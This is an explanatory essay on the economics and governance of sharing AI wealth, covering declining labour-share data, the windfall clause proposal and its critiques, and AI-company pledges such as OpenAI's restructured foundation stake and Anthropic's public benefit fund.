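Whether wages survive depends a good deal on what people buy as machine-made goods get cheaper. Suppose a family spends $50 on machine-made goods and $50 on work done by people, such as childcare, and the price of the machine-made goods then falls by 90%. If the family buys five times as many of them, it spends $25 on them and has $75 left for human work. If it finds new uses for them and buys fifteen times as many, it spends $75 on them and has only $25 left. In the first case, the share of income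 that goes to workers could rise even though AI had become very productive.

People may keep paying for human teachers, nurses, musicians and waiters because they value the human contact. As Thompson notes, people found other things to do for one another when farm jobs disappeared. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want human teachers, but a government that no longer depends on a skilled workforce has no reason to pay for schools. That seems to underrate the influence parents have as voters. A harder problem is that the remaining work can support most people only if they are able to do it and enough customers have money to pay them.

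Democracies already support many people whom employers don't need. Retired people do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions. Pensioners may get more sympathy than the permanently unemployed would, because they contributed earlier and younger voters expect to grow old. But if most voters lost their wages, the unemployed would be the majority and might depend less on other voters' sympathy.

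Governments have also found new ways to raise money when the economy changed. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) describes the modern income tax of the early twentieth century and the later spread of value added tax as responses, sometimes late ones, to major economic shifts.

Trammell and Patel are pessimistic about markets, but they think AI should make redistribution easier while democracy lasts. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. They see owners' ability to invest in other countries as the main obstacle. If capital earns 5% a year and investors put all their new money into whichever of two similar countries has lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other in around a decade. At a return of 100%, this takes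 less than a year.

### The evidence in late 2026

American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). A broader Commerce Department measure, pay and benefits as a share of gross domestic income, fell to 49.6%. If that continues, 2026 will be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

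AI can't be responsible for most of the decline, because the Bureau's measure was falling long before companies had today's AI systems. It stood at 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026). Still, the recent drop was quick, with the measure falling a full percentage point between the first and third quarters of 2026.

So far workers' share of income has fallen, but they have not lost much work. Over the year to the third quarter, total hours rose by 0.2% and output per hour by 2.4%, but hourly pay rose by only 0.7% after inflation. Profits per unit of output at non-financial companies rose by 18.7%. Workers are slightly better off, but owners are taking most of the gain. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since late 2019, barely above the long-run average of 2.2% and far below the rate in Tabarrok's most dramatic scenario. He concedes that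 redistribution becomes very difficult if the labour share falls sharply while growth stays ordinary.

Findings on young workers are mixed. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The Banque de France reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations, but found no clear drop in the total number employed. Statistics Canada found that youth hiring had also weakened in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests AI is not the only cause. Employers may be hiring fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone, but a weak job market could produce a similar pattern.

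Ownership is already very unequal. In 2022, 42% of Americans held no shares, even through a fund. Much of the new AI wealth has also arisen in private companies, whose shares mostly belong to founders, early employees and large investors. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and 19% by the time Trammell and Patel wrote. Ordinary savers own small pieces indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. But Milanovic (2026) observes in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI* that the owners of AI companies, like shareholders in general, are already well-off, so a rising capital share means higher incomes for the rich unless ownership spreads.

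## The windfall clause

If AI could leave most people with little bargaining power, there is a case for securing a share of its profits early, while companies still want goodwill and nobody knows which of them will win. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a way to do this, called a "windfall clause", in *Superintelligence* (2014). Shareholders of a company that adopted the clause would keep all profits up to a very high ceiling, such as $1 trillion a year, and everything above it would go to humanity at large, perhaps in equal shares. The company could then make money while following what Bostrom called the common good principle, that people should develop superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) only to benefit all of humanity and in line with widely shared ethical ideals.

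Bostrom thought the promise would cost a company almost nothing, because hardly any company would ever reach the ceiling. A country could similarly promise to share the excess if its GDP ever passed, say, 90% of world output. He expected such promises to start out voluntary and perhaps later become laws and treaties.

In a 2019 talk called *The Windfall Clause*, Cullen O'Keefe described a year of work at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI on putting Bostrom's principle into practice. O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues published the detailed proposal in a 2020 report of the same name. They offered it as a starting point for discussion and wrote that they were not very confident anyone should adopt it.

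### From profit to payment

A company that builds or uses AI capable of earning enormous profits would sign a contract with a "distributor", the body that would receive and spend the company's payments. The company would owe a payment for any year in which its profit before income tax, including the profits of its subsidiaries, exceeded 0.1% of gross world product, the combined output of all countries.

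O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate the obligation with brackets like those of an income tax. Suppose world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion, or 2.5% of it.

| Part of the profit, relative to world output | Size | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | $120 billion | 0% | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $1,080 billion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| From 1% to 10% | $1,800 billion | 20% | $360 billion |
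| Total | $3,000 billion | 12.4% on average | $370.8 billion |

A rate of 50% applies to any profit above 10% of world output, which here would be $12 trillion.

The $371 billion payment is somewhat more than Sahoo and colleagues' estimate of the yearly cost of nearly ending extreme poverty. Divided equally among eight billion people, it comes to about $46 each. Under Bostrom's simpler version, with a ceiling of $1 trillion, the same company would pay $2 trillion. But a company that loses every dollar above a ceiling has no reason to earn more than that, whereas the brackets let it keep at least half of each extra dollar before tax.

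The 1% rate is about what large American companies already give to charity, and its main purpose is practice. Small early payments would give the distributor time to get organised and make it harder for the company to argue in court years later that it never meant to be bound.

Measuring profit as a share of world output keeps normal economic growth from turning an ordinary profit into a windfall, but it also reduces the payment if AI makes the whole economy grow. If world output doubled to $240 trillion and the company still earned $3 trillion, it would owe $142 billion instead of $371 billion.

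The amount owed also depends on how many companies share the profits. One company that earned $6 trillion would owe $971 billion, while five that earned $1.2 trillion each would owe only $54 billion in total. The clause is therefore a remedy for extreme concentration in a single company, and a handful of very profitable AI companies could give less than 1% of their profits. Lower thresholds would solve this, but they would make the promise more expensive, and companies would be harder to persuade to make it.

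In 2018 only the oil company Saudi Aramco earned enough profit to pass the lowest threshold. Apple, the most profitable technology company, made a profit equal to about 0.06% of world output. Technology companies have since grown into the second bracket. In their 2024 financial years Apple reported about $123 billion of profit before tax and Alphabet about $120 billion, when world output was roughly $111 trillion. Each would have owed around $100 million. The brackets count profit from any source, so they would include Apple's profit from phones, which made up most of its total. With world output at $120 trillion, Alphabet or Nvidia would need more than $120 billion of pretax profit in 2026 to owe anything, and $1.2 trillion to reach the 20% rate.

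### Who gets the money and who can sue for it

O'Keefe and colleagues sketch three possible global distributors. The first is a panel of experts that would fund whichever projects improve human welfare most. The second is a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary. The third would pay for AI projects that advance the United Nations' development goals.

The distributor could take the company to court, since it would be a party to the contract. Enforcement could be difficult, because American courts don't usually enforce a bare promise to make a gift. But they treat promises to charities more favourably, and some states require only that somebody has acted in reliance on the promise. Setting up the distributor would probably count as reliance.

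The distributor also needs oversight. Usually only a state's attorney general can sue a charity's managers for misusing its money, and attorneys general have little incentive to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues borrow a solution from the legal scholar Geoffrey Manne, who proposed that a charity's founding documents should give an outside party the right to monitor and sue its managers. Under the trust, the beneficiaries could sue too.

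### Why a company might sign early

The main attraction of a windfall clause is that promising to give away an unlikely fortune costs a company little. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060 onwards, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. If it succeeded, it would owe $488 billion a year. They discount each payment by 10% for every year until it is due, and then by 99% because the company has only a 1% chance of owing it. The expected cost in today's money is $649 million, about 60% more than the largest American corporate donor gave in cash in 2015.

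The expected cost is much higher if the windfall is closer. With a 10% chance of the same payments starting in ten years, the same method gives an expected cost of about $170 billion, or a sixth of the value of a $1 trillion company. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledged that the promise would become harder to obtain as the prospect of a windfall grew clearer, and much of their case for signing rests on conditions in 2020 that no longer apply to the leading developers.

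The benefits of signing would begin at once. The company's customers and the AI researchers it hopes to hire might think better of it. O'Keefe and colleagues cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. That figure is optimistic for AI researchers, since many wealthy employers bid for them, but even a small advantage in hiring would be valuable.

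A company might also sign to protect itself from governments. During the development of the atomic bomb, the mining company Union Minière made huge profits from uranium in the Belgian Congo. By 1946 it feared criticism and nationalisation, so it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. The governor turned it down because he didn't want to draw attention to how much the company had made.

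Signing could draw the same kind of attention, since it suggests that a company expects to become enormous. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that it suggests the opposite, because directors who expected a windfall soon would be less willing to promise to share it. Their reply is logical, but it creates a problem for the proposal because it implies that the companies most likely to sign are the least likely to pay.

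### The legal case

A company's directors have a duty to its shareholders, who might object to giving away hundreds of billions of dollars. O'Keefe and colleagues focus on Delaware, where many of the largest American companies are incorporated. Courts there seldom second-guess an honest business decision, and they accept that donations can benefit a company by creating goodwill.

The size of a gift still has to be reasonable. Delaware courts use as a guide the federal tax rule that lets companies deduct donations of up to 10% of taxable income. In the one case on this point, a judge approved a settlement that included gifts to a museum, which one side valued at 15–17% of the company's net income. The 12.4% owed in the example above falls between the 10% guide and that valuation, but a company earning $20 trillion in the same economy would owe 31%.

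O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the decision by its expected cost on the day of signing. They compare the decision to granting share options. In 2005 Facebook gave its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, options to buy shares at six cents each. Investors had valued the company at $100 million earlier that year. He later made more than $5.3 billion from the options, before tax. The options were a reasonable reward when Facebook issued them, even though nobody could have justified paying him that sum in 2005.

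The comparison is persuasive for a company with a remote chance of a windfall. Directors who committed to give away an expected $170 billion would find the decision harder to justify, and would need to show benefits of a similar size. The legal form of some AI companies may help them. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose.

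Shareholders would have little time to challenge a clause once it is in force. Delaware courts normally allow three years from the original decision to challenge a breach of directors' duties. Shareholders who sued in 1990 over a ten-year shipping contract signed in 1986 argued that each new payment was a new wrong, but the court disagreed. Judges are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent third party, and the distributor would be one.

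Companies elsewhere would face different rules. Chinese company law requires businesses to "bear social responsibilities", but this duty is unenforceable. English law resembles Delaware's in many respects, but *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a comparison of the two, concludes that several differences could make a windfall clause hard to enforce in the United Kingdom.

### Would rivals join?

A clause might also make AI development safer, because companies would have less to gain from beating one another. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) tests this by adding a clause to an earlier model of an AI race, developed by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

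In the model, each company has a fixed level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. Safety slows development, so a company's score is its capability minus its safety, and the company with the highest score wins. If there is a disaster, every company gets 0. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", a measure of how much companies mind losing to a rival. If e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

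Suppose two companies know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. To overtake, the runner-up has to be 0.2 less safe than the leader. If the leader's safety is 0.4, the runner-up can win with a safety of 0.2, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.2. If it accepts defeat, it gets half of 0.4, which is also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader were any safer, the runner-up would do better by cutting corners and winning. The leader therefore stays at 0.4, and the race has a 60% chance of ending in disaster. More generally:

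leader's safety = lead ÷ enmity, up to a maximum of 1

Now let the winner give away a share τ of the prize. Bova and colleagues write d (in their notation, e with the subscript wc) for how much companies dislike seeing the money go to the chosen causes, again on a scale where 1 is as bad as a disaster. The winner and the losers are assumed to value the donations equally. The more the winner gives away, the less it matters who wins, and enmity falls to:

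new enmity = e × (1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τd)

If d is 0.2, the model gives these results for the two companies above.

| Share of the prize pledged | Chance of avoiding disaster | Leader's expected payoff | Runner-up's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 72% | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| 65% | 100% | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Both companies do far better by promising to give away most of the prize, because a large share of a safe prize is worth more to them than all of a prize they will probably never enjoy.

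Companies might also have to decide before they know who is ahead. In Bova and colleagues' main example, with two companies and e at 0.5, both would pledge the entire prize if d is at most about 0.4. With five companies the race is more dangerous, and their formula raises the limit to about 0.67. At that limit, companies would sign even if they would rather see a rival win than the money go to the chosen causes.

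These results depend on generous assumptions. The clause takes effect only if every competitor signs, so one serious developer that refused, perhaps in another country, could stop it. Other assumptions are that there is only one winner, that it keeps its word, that a disaster hurts all the companies equally, and that nobody can earn a windfall without risking a disaster.

Bova and colleagues conclude that companies would rarely want to abandon a clause once they learned who was ahead. They accept that a leader would try to weaken a strong clause, as the table suggests, since the leader gets 0.87 from a 65% pledge and 0.80 from a full one. But in their model, a company with a lead of 0.5 or more wants no clause at all. It is already completely safe, so it would get 1 without the clause and 0.80 with a full pledge. In their main example, where capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2,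 a lead that large occurs 56% of the time.

The clause isn't needed for safety in those cases, so the model's argument about safety still holds. The argument about sharing wealth is weaker, because the company with a commanding lead is both the most likely to earn a windfall and the most eager to escape its promise. Only the contract's legal force would make the company keep that promise.

### Trying to get out of it

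In a 2020 critique, later posted on the Effective Altruism Forum as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI researcher Jan Leike questioned how much force a contract would have against a company with trillions of dollars. He imagines a company that makes $11 trillion in a year and owes $10 trillion of it under the clause. It would be rational for the company to spend almost that much on lawyers to escape that one payment, while whoever drafts the clause today might have $10 million, a millionth as much.

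Leike could find no legal battle nearly so lopsided. In the "McLibel" case of the 1990s, McDonald's reportedly spent several million dollars suing two activists in London, who spent about £30,000 defending themselves. The ratio was less than a thousand to one, and the activists still lost most of the case. A commenter replied that spending on lawyers has diminishing returns, and that beyond some point the outcome depends on the evidence and the judge. This seems right about arguments in court, but a company with that much money could also pay for lobbying, years of delay or a change in the law.

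O'Keefe and colleagues explain why the more obvious ways to avoid paying wouldn't work. A company couldn't hide profits in a subsidiary, because the clause would count them. It couldn't pay everything out as dividends first, because the law lets companies pay dividends only from what remains after their debts. It could sell its AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the price would count as profit. If the AI was worth $9 trillion and the clause took two-thirds of that, the shareholders would gain nothing from a sale for less than $9 trillion.

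A company can keep its reported profit low by spending nearly all its revenue on research and on training new models, even while its shares become enormously valuable. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing the payment on the company's stock-market value instead of profit, because managers would be less willing to push that value down. But the company could then owe money in a year when it made no profit.

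They are least confident that the clause could be enforced against a company powerful enough to ignore the courts, or to bribe or threaten the people who run them. They suggest giving the distributor shares in the company and access to any AI that would help the company in a lawsuit, and making the company pay the distributor's legal costs. None of these measures would be much use if the rule of law had already broken down.

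Investors could weaken a clause much earlier by putting their money into companies that haven't signed. To counter this, a company could pay the distributor in shares and let new investors buy a class of shares with a prior claim on any windfall. That would protect the company's ability to raise money, but each new investor with a prior claim would reduce what the public could expect to receive.

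### Who would control the money

Even a company that kept its promise might not share much power. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, a post on the same forum, argues that the clause would in practice give chief executives control of the money. A founder who owns 10% of a company can normally spend 10% of its profits. Under a clause that takes half the profits, the founder's own share falls to 5%, but the founder may also choose which causes receive the other 50%. A founder with strong political interests could easily prefer this arrangement.

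A promise to fund causes that rivals oppose wouldn't reassure them. This undermines the assumption in Bova and colleagues' model that winners and losers value the donations equally. Suppose e is 0.5 and the winner gives away everything. If the winner values its donations as highly as profits, it still gets 1. If the losers think the donations are no better than the winner keeping the money, they still get 0.5. The gap and the temptation to cut corners are then the same as with no clause. If the losers think the donations are worse than that, the race becomes more dangerous.

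Commenters pointed out that O'Keefe and colleagues want independent distributors, so the chief executive shouldn't control the spending. Larks replied that executives would still have a lot of influence over how their company set up its distributor. Having the board supervise the spending wouldn't help much either, since the boards of technology companies are often full of the founder's friends. Larks' better suggestion is for companies to agree on the beneficiaries in advance. If every company promised equal cash payments to everyone, for example, it would matter much less which of them won.

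### Taxes and seizure

A government could also take the windfall before it reached the distributor. The clause is a private contract, so it can't stop a state from taxing or nationalising a company. O'Keefe and colleagues hope that a company committed to sharing its profits worldwide would be a less tempting target, because other countries would protest if its host government seized those profits. This might restrain a small state, but foreign protests seem unlikely to determine what the United States or China does with the most valuable company in the world.

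The clause could also conflict with taxes. Larks notes that it counts profit before tax, while American companies can deduct gifts only up to 10% of their taxable income. In the top bracket, a company would owe the distributor 50 cents of each extra dollar and, at the current federal rate of 21%, about 19 cents in tax. If the government raised its rate to 60%, the company would owe more than a dollar for each extra dollar it earned. Basing the clause on profit after tax would prevent this. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, suggest releasing the company from its promise if the combined burden became unreasonable.

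Many people would prefer a tax to the clause, since elected governments would then decide how to spend the money. O'Keefe and colleagues agree that taxation may be better, and defend the clause mainly as something a few companies could adopt without waiting for a political majority. Governments could also copy the clause's structure. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, a later proposal for letting people around the world buy shares in AI companies, mentions an extra tax of 10 percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion or 1% of GDP.

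### Nobody has signed

No leading AI developer is known to have adopted a windfall clause. In 2023 Larks knew of no company that had set up a legally binding trust for this purpose. OpenAI's former profit cap was similar, but it limited each investor's returns and didn't depend on the company's share of the world economy.

Anthropic's promise in October 2026 to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund is different again, because it applies whether or not the company ever makes extraordinary profits. *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has settled who will choose the beneficiaries of its plans.

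## What founders of great fortunes give, and what AI founders and firms have pledged

Since no leading AI company is known to have signed a windfall clause, the public's share of an AI fortune depends largely on what its owners choose to give. Owners of earlier fortunes differed widely in what they gave.

### From Carnegie to the Giving Pledge

Andrew Carnegie, who thought it disgraceful to die rich, gave away about $350 million, most of his fortune, according to AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026). He couldn't give his money away fast enough, so he put what remained into a trust that still makes grants. John D. Rockefeller, the founder of Standard Oil, gave roughly $540 million to universities, medical research and public health, but passed nearly as much to his son. The railway owner Cornelius Vanderbilt gave little apart from $1 million, about 1% of what he left at his death, to found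 the university named after him. People remember Carnegie and Rockefeller partly because they were unusual, so they are a poor guide to what most rich industrialists did.

In 2010 Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, which asks billionaires to give more than half their wealth to charity during their lives or in their wills. More than 250 individuals, couples and families have signed. The pledge is a moral commitment and is not legally binding.

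The Institute for Policy Studies, a left-wing American think tank, reviewed the pledge in 2025. Of the 57 American individuals and couples who signed in the first year, 32 were still billionaires, and their combined wealth had grown by 283%, or 166% after inflation. Only one living couple among the original signatories, Laura and John Arnold, had given away more than half of their wealth. Of the 22 American signatories who had died, eight had met the pledge.

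The organisation behind the pledge called the review misleading and its data incomplete. The growth figure does leave out everyone who stopped being a billionaire, including those who did so by giving, and Mark Zuckerberg's very large gains push it up. Signatories can also keep the promise in their wills, so a living billionaire who has grown richer hasn't broken it. The record of signatories who have died is harder to excuse, although estates can take years to pay out.

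Buffett has been exceptionally generous and has still become much richer. He was worth a little over $40 billion when he began giving away his shares in 2006. By mid-2025 he had given about $60 billion and still had well over $100 billion. Most billionaires give far less. Forethought estimates that they give away about 6% of their returns, which at a 5% return is about 0.3% of their wealth a year.

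### How a fortune outgrows its owner's giving

Suppose a fortune earns 7% a year and its owner gives away 1% of it at the end of each year. The fortune is then multiplied every year by:

(1 + return) × (1 − share given) = 1.07 × 0.99 ≈ 1.059

At those rates, the fortune grows by almost 6% a year and doubles about every 12 years. To keep it level, the owner would have to give away about 6.5% of it (0.07 ÷ 1.07) every year. The table starts with $10 billion and ignores tax and personal spending.

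| Share given each year | Total given over 20 years | Fortune after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | $1.3 billion | $36.4 billion |
| 1% | $3.9 billion | $31.7 billion |
| 5% | $12.6 billion | $13.9 billion |
| 10% | $15.3 billion | $4.7 billion |

An owner in the second row gives away nearly $4 billion, equal to 39% of the original fortune, and still ends up three times as rich as at the start. After inflation and gifts, the wealth of the 32 surviving pledgers still grew by about 6.7% a year. To hold it steady, they would have had to give away roughly another 6% of it each year.

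### Foundations and donor-advised funds

Many large gifts don't reach a working charity for years. The Institute for Policy Studies estimates that the original American pledgers have given about $206 billion, and that about 80% of this went to private foundations, often the donors' own.

American private foundations must pay out at least 5% of their assets a year, which is low enough for most of them to last indefinitely. If a donor puts $100 into a foundation that earns 7% and pays out 5%, charities receive about $5 in the first year. It takes about 17 years for them to receive $100 in total, and by then the foundation is worth more than at the start. Charities may get less than this, because reasonable administrative costs count towards the 5%. These foundations' assets grew from $145 billion in 1990 to $1.2 trillion in 2020.

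A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity, which may be linked to an investment company such as Fidelity. The charity holds the money until the donor recommends a grant. The donor gives up legal ownership and takes the full tax deduction at once, but no federal rule sets a deadline for the account to pay out. Donations to these funds rose from $10 billion in 2007 to almost $86 billion in 2022, and their assets rose from $32 billion to $229 billion.

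On average, donor-advised funds distribute more than a fifth of their assets each year, a much higher share than most foundations do. But sponsors don't have to report on each account, so a few very active accounts could raise the average while many others give little or nothing. A foundation can also meet its 5% payout requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund.

Waiting to distribute money can be sensible when good projects are scarce, but it makes announced gifts hard to compare. MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, gave more than $5.7 billion to many different working charities in 2020. Elon Musk gave about the same amount to his own foundation in 2021. Only Scott's donations had already reached organisations that could spend them on their work.

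### OpenAI's profit cap and its replacement

OpenAI tried to settle how its future profits would be divided before it had made them. It started as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take outside investment but limited what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, later investors had lower limits, and everything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. If one of the first investors had put in $10 million and the stake had earned $5 billion, the investor would have kept $1 billion and the nonprofit would have received $4 billion.

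In October 2025 OpenAI removed the caps and gave its investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130 billion at the time according to AFP.

Whether the public gained from this depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. Suppose the caps would have let investors and employees take $1 trillion altogether before the nonprofit received anything. (This figure is invented, and the real order of payments was more complicated.)

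| Total value for owners | Nonprofit's part with the caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $260 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

With these numbers, the nonprofit does better with the shares if the total stays below about $1.35 trillion. Above that it does worse, and far worse in the extreme case for which OpenAI designed the caps. The Foundation has a right to extra shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, but OpenAI hasn't said how many. The Foundation's percentage can also fall as the company issues new shares to other investors.

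The Foundation owns its shares outright and must use its assets for charitable purposes, under the supervision of state attorneys general. It also appoints the company's board, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). But at the restructuring the two boards had nearly the same members, which makes the Foundation a weak check on the company.

The OpenAI Foundation has been slow to turn its shares into grants. When OpenAI restructured, the Foundation promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks, but set no timetable. Pollard and Grantham-Philips report that it committed $1 billion to grants in 2026. That is about 0.8% of its stake's value in 2025, and a fortune of that size earning 7% a year would keep growing despite grants on that scale.

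### The terms of Anthropic's fund

Anthropic announced its plan for a Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, a month before its shares began trading. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% "for every 50% increase in the company's value above a set baseline". The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly, such as workers who lose income because of AI. It won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving.

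Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, which made 5% of its shares worth about $48 billion. Its initial public offering (IPO) valued the company at $1.5 trillion, which makes the same 5% worth $75 billion.

The rule for adding shares is ambiguous about whether the 50% steps compound. If they do, the first comes at 1.5 times the baseline and the second at 2.25 times. At ten times the baseline, the company has passed five steps, because 1.5⁵ is about 7.6 and 1.5⁶ is about 11.4. The fund then holds 5% + (5 × 2%) = 15%.

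If each step is instead half the original baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. Reaching ten times the baseline is an increase of 900%, or 18 steps of 50%. The fund then holds 5% + (18 × 2%) = 41%.

| Value relative to the baseline | Fund's share if steps compound | Fund's share if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 7% | 9% |
| 5 | 11% | 21% |
| 10 | 15% | 41% |
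| 25 | 19% | 101% |

The second reading fits the wording better, since every increase is measured from "a set baseline". But the last row suggests that Anthropic can't have meant this rule to run without a limit, because the fund would eventually own more than the whole company. The announcement doesn't give the baseline either. If the baseline is $965 billion, the company has already passed the first step. If it is the IPO valuation, the company would have to be worth $2.25 trillion to reach that step.

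The difference between 15% and 41% may never matter, because the board can decline to add anything. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects three of the company's seven directors, and the shareholders elect three (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). The trust nominates the seventh, but the board's nominating committee, which the co-founders are likely to control, has to agree. The trustees have no financial interest in the company (Anthropic, 2026, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*), so the directors they choose may be more willing than ordinary directors to give shares away.

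The board will also have to consider large bills. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that about $70.7 billion of the company's contractual commitments, mostly for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026. Giving shares to the fund costs no cash, but the company can't sell those shares to pay suppliers.

Stockholders still had to approve the fund on 26 October, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) noted. By early December Anthropic had apparently not announced their approval or any payment from the fund. Approval shouldn't be difficult, since the co-founders together hold 50.1% of the vote on general matters and could pass an ordinary resolution by themselves.

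### A fund that the company owns

Anthropic plans to set up the fund as a limited liability company (LLC) that it wholly owns. Zuckerberg uses the same legal form for his philanthropy. Unlike a private foundation, an LLC doesn't have to file public tax returns or distribute a minimum amount each year, which for a foundation holding $75 billion would be about $3.75 billion.

The LLC has some advantages for the public. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the LLC can make payments to individuals that a charity couldn't. If AI suddenly put a million people out of work, the fund could send them money without having to meet the requirements of charity law. Anthropic also gets no tax deduction until the shares reach a public charity, so taxpayers don't subsidise money that sits in the fund.

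But Anthropic controls everything in the fund until the fund gives it away. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell University, told AFP that the company keeps control of the decisions and that transparency is voluntary. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and to publish more about its governance. Mittendorf also told Pollard and Grantham-Philips that the announcement is mostly a statement of intent. That seems accurate, and it makes the fund a weaker commitment than the OpenAI Foundation's stake. Anthropic could strengthen the commitment by giving the fund independent directors and a minimum payout.

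### The co-founders and their staff

Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. That share is worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Their combined stake is therefore worth about $140 billion, and giving away $112 billion would leave them with an average of $4 billion each.

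An 80% pledge is much more demanding than the Giving Pledge's 50%. Because the co-founders promised a fraction of their shares, the gift also grows with the share price, whereas a fixed sum would become a smaller part of their wealth as the price rose. But even this pledge needn't leave them with less money than they have now. If the shares rose by 7% a year and the co-founders gave away the same number of shares each year for 20 years, the fifth they kept would then be worth about $108 billion.

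Employees also give shares, and the company matches their gifts. Olson reports that early staff could get a three-to-one match and that about half of all employees take part in the programme. At the offer price of $83 a share, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the sale closed, an early employee who gave 100 shares would donate $8,300. The company would add 300 shares, so the charity would receive $33,200 in total.

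Shareholders bear the cost of the match, because each new share slightly reduces everyone else's stake in the company. The Information's *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* reported in October that the company's figures for prospective investors showed this cost as a non-cash expense.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good through the fund, the co-founders' pledge and the staff programme. The fund accounts for 5 percentage points and the co-founders for about 7.5, which leaves roughly 7.5 for employees' gifts and the company's match. This estimate is rough because Anthropic gave the 20% figure before it issued new shares in the IPO.

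A charity that receives these gifts can sell the shares and spend the proceeds, but it has little say in how Anthropic behaves. The company matches donations with shares that carry no general vote. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that two charities that own Anthropic shares have signed irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, vote on their behalf.

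### Musk's promise and how the commitments compare

Just after Anthropic's announcement, Musk said he would give one share of SpaceX, which owns the AI model Grok, to every child in the United States. *The Fine Print of AI Philanthropy* (Pillai 2026) puts the cost at around $10 billion. The country has about 73 million children, so each would receive a share worth roughly $137. Even if SpaceX became ten times as valuable, the share would be worth $1,370, which wouldn't replace a month of a parent's lost wages.

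One advantage of Musk's plan over the larger pledges is that he has already named the beneficiaries. Once the children own the shares, no donor can redirect the money to a favourite cause. The sizes of Anthropic's commitments in the table are based on its IPO valuation.

| Commitment | Size | What triggers it | Who controls the money | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019–2025 | All returns above the caps | Returns high enough to reach the caps | OpenAI's nonprofit | Binding on investors until OpenAI renegotiated it |
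| OpenAI Foundation's stake | 26%, about $130 billion in 2025 | Nothing further | The Foundation's board | Ownership, under charity law |
| Anthropic's fund | 5%, about $75 billion | Stockholder approval | Anthropic | A company plan |
| Additions to the fund | 2% per step | A 50% rise in value and a board decision | Anthropic | None, since the board may refuse |
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | 80% of their equity, about $112 billion | The co-founders' own decisions | The co-founders, until they give | A personal promise |
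| Anthropic staff gifts and match | Very roughly $110 billion | Employees' gifts | Employees and the charities they choose | Firm once the shares reach a charity |
| Musk's SpaceX shares | About $10 billion | Musk's decision | Musk, then the children | A public promise |

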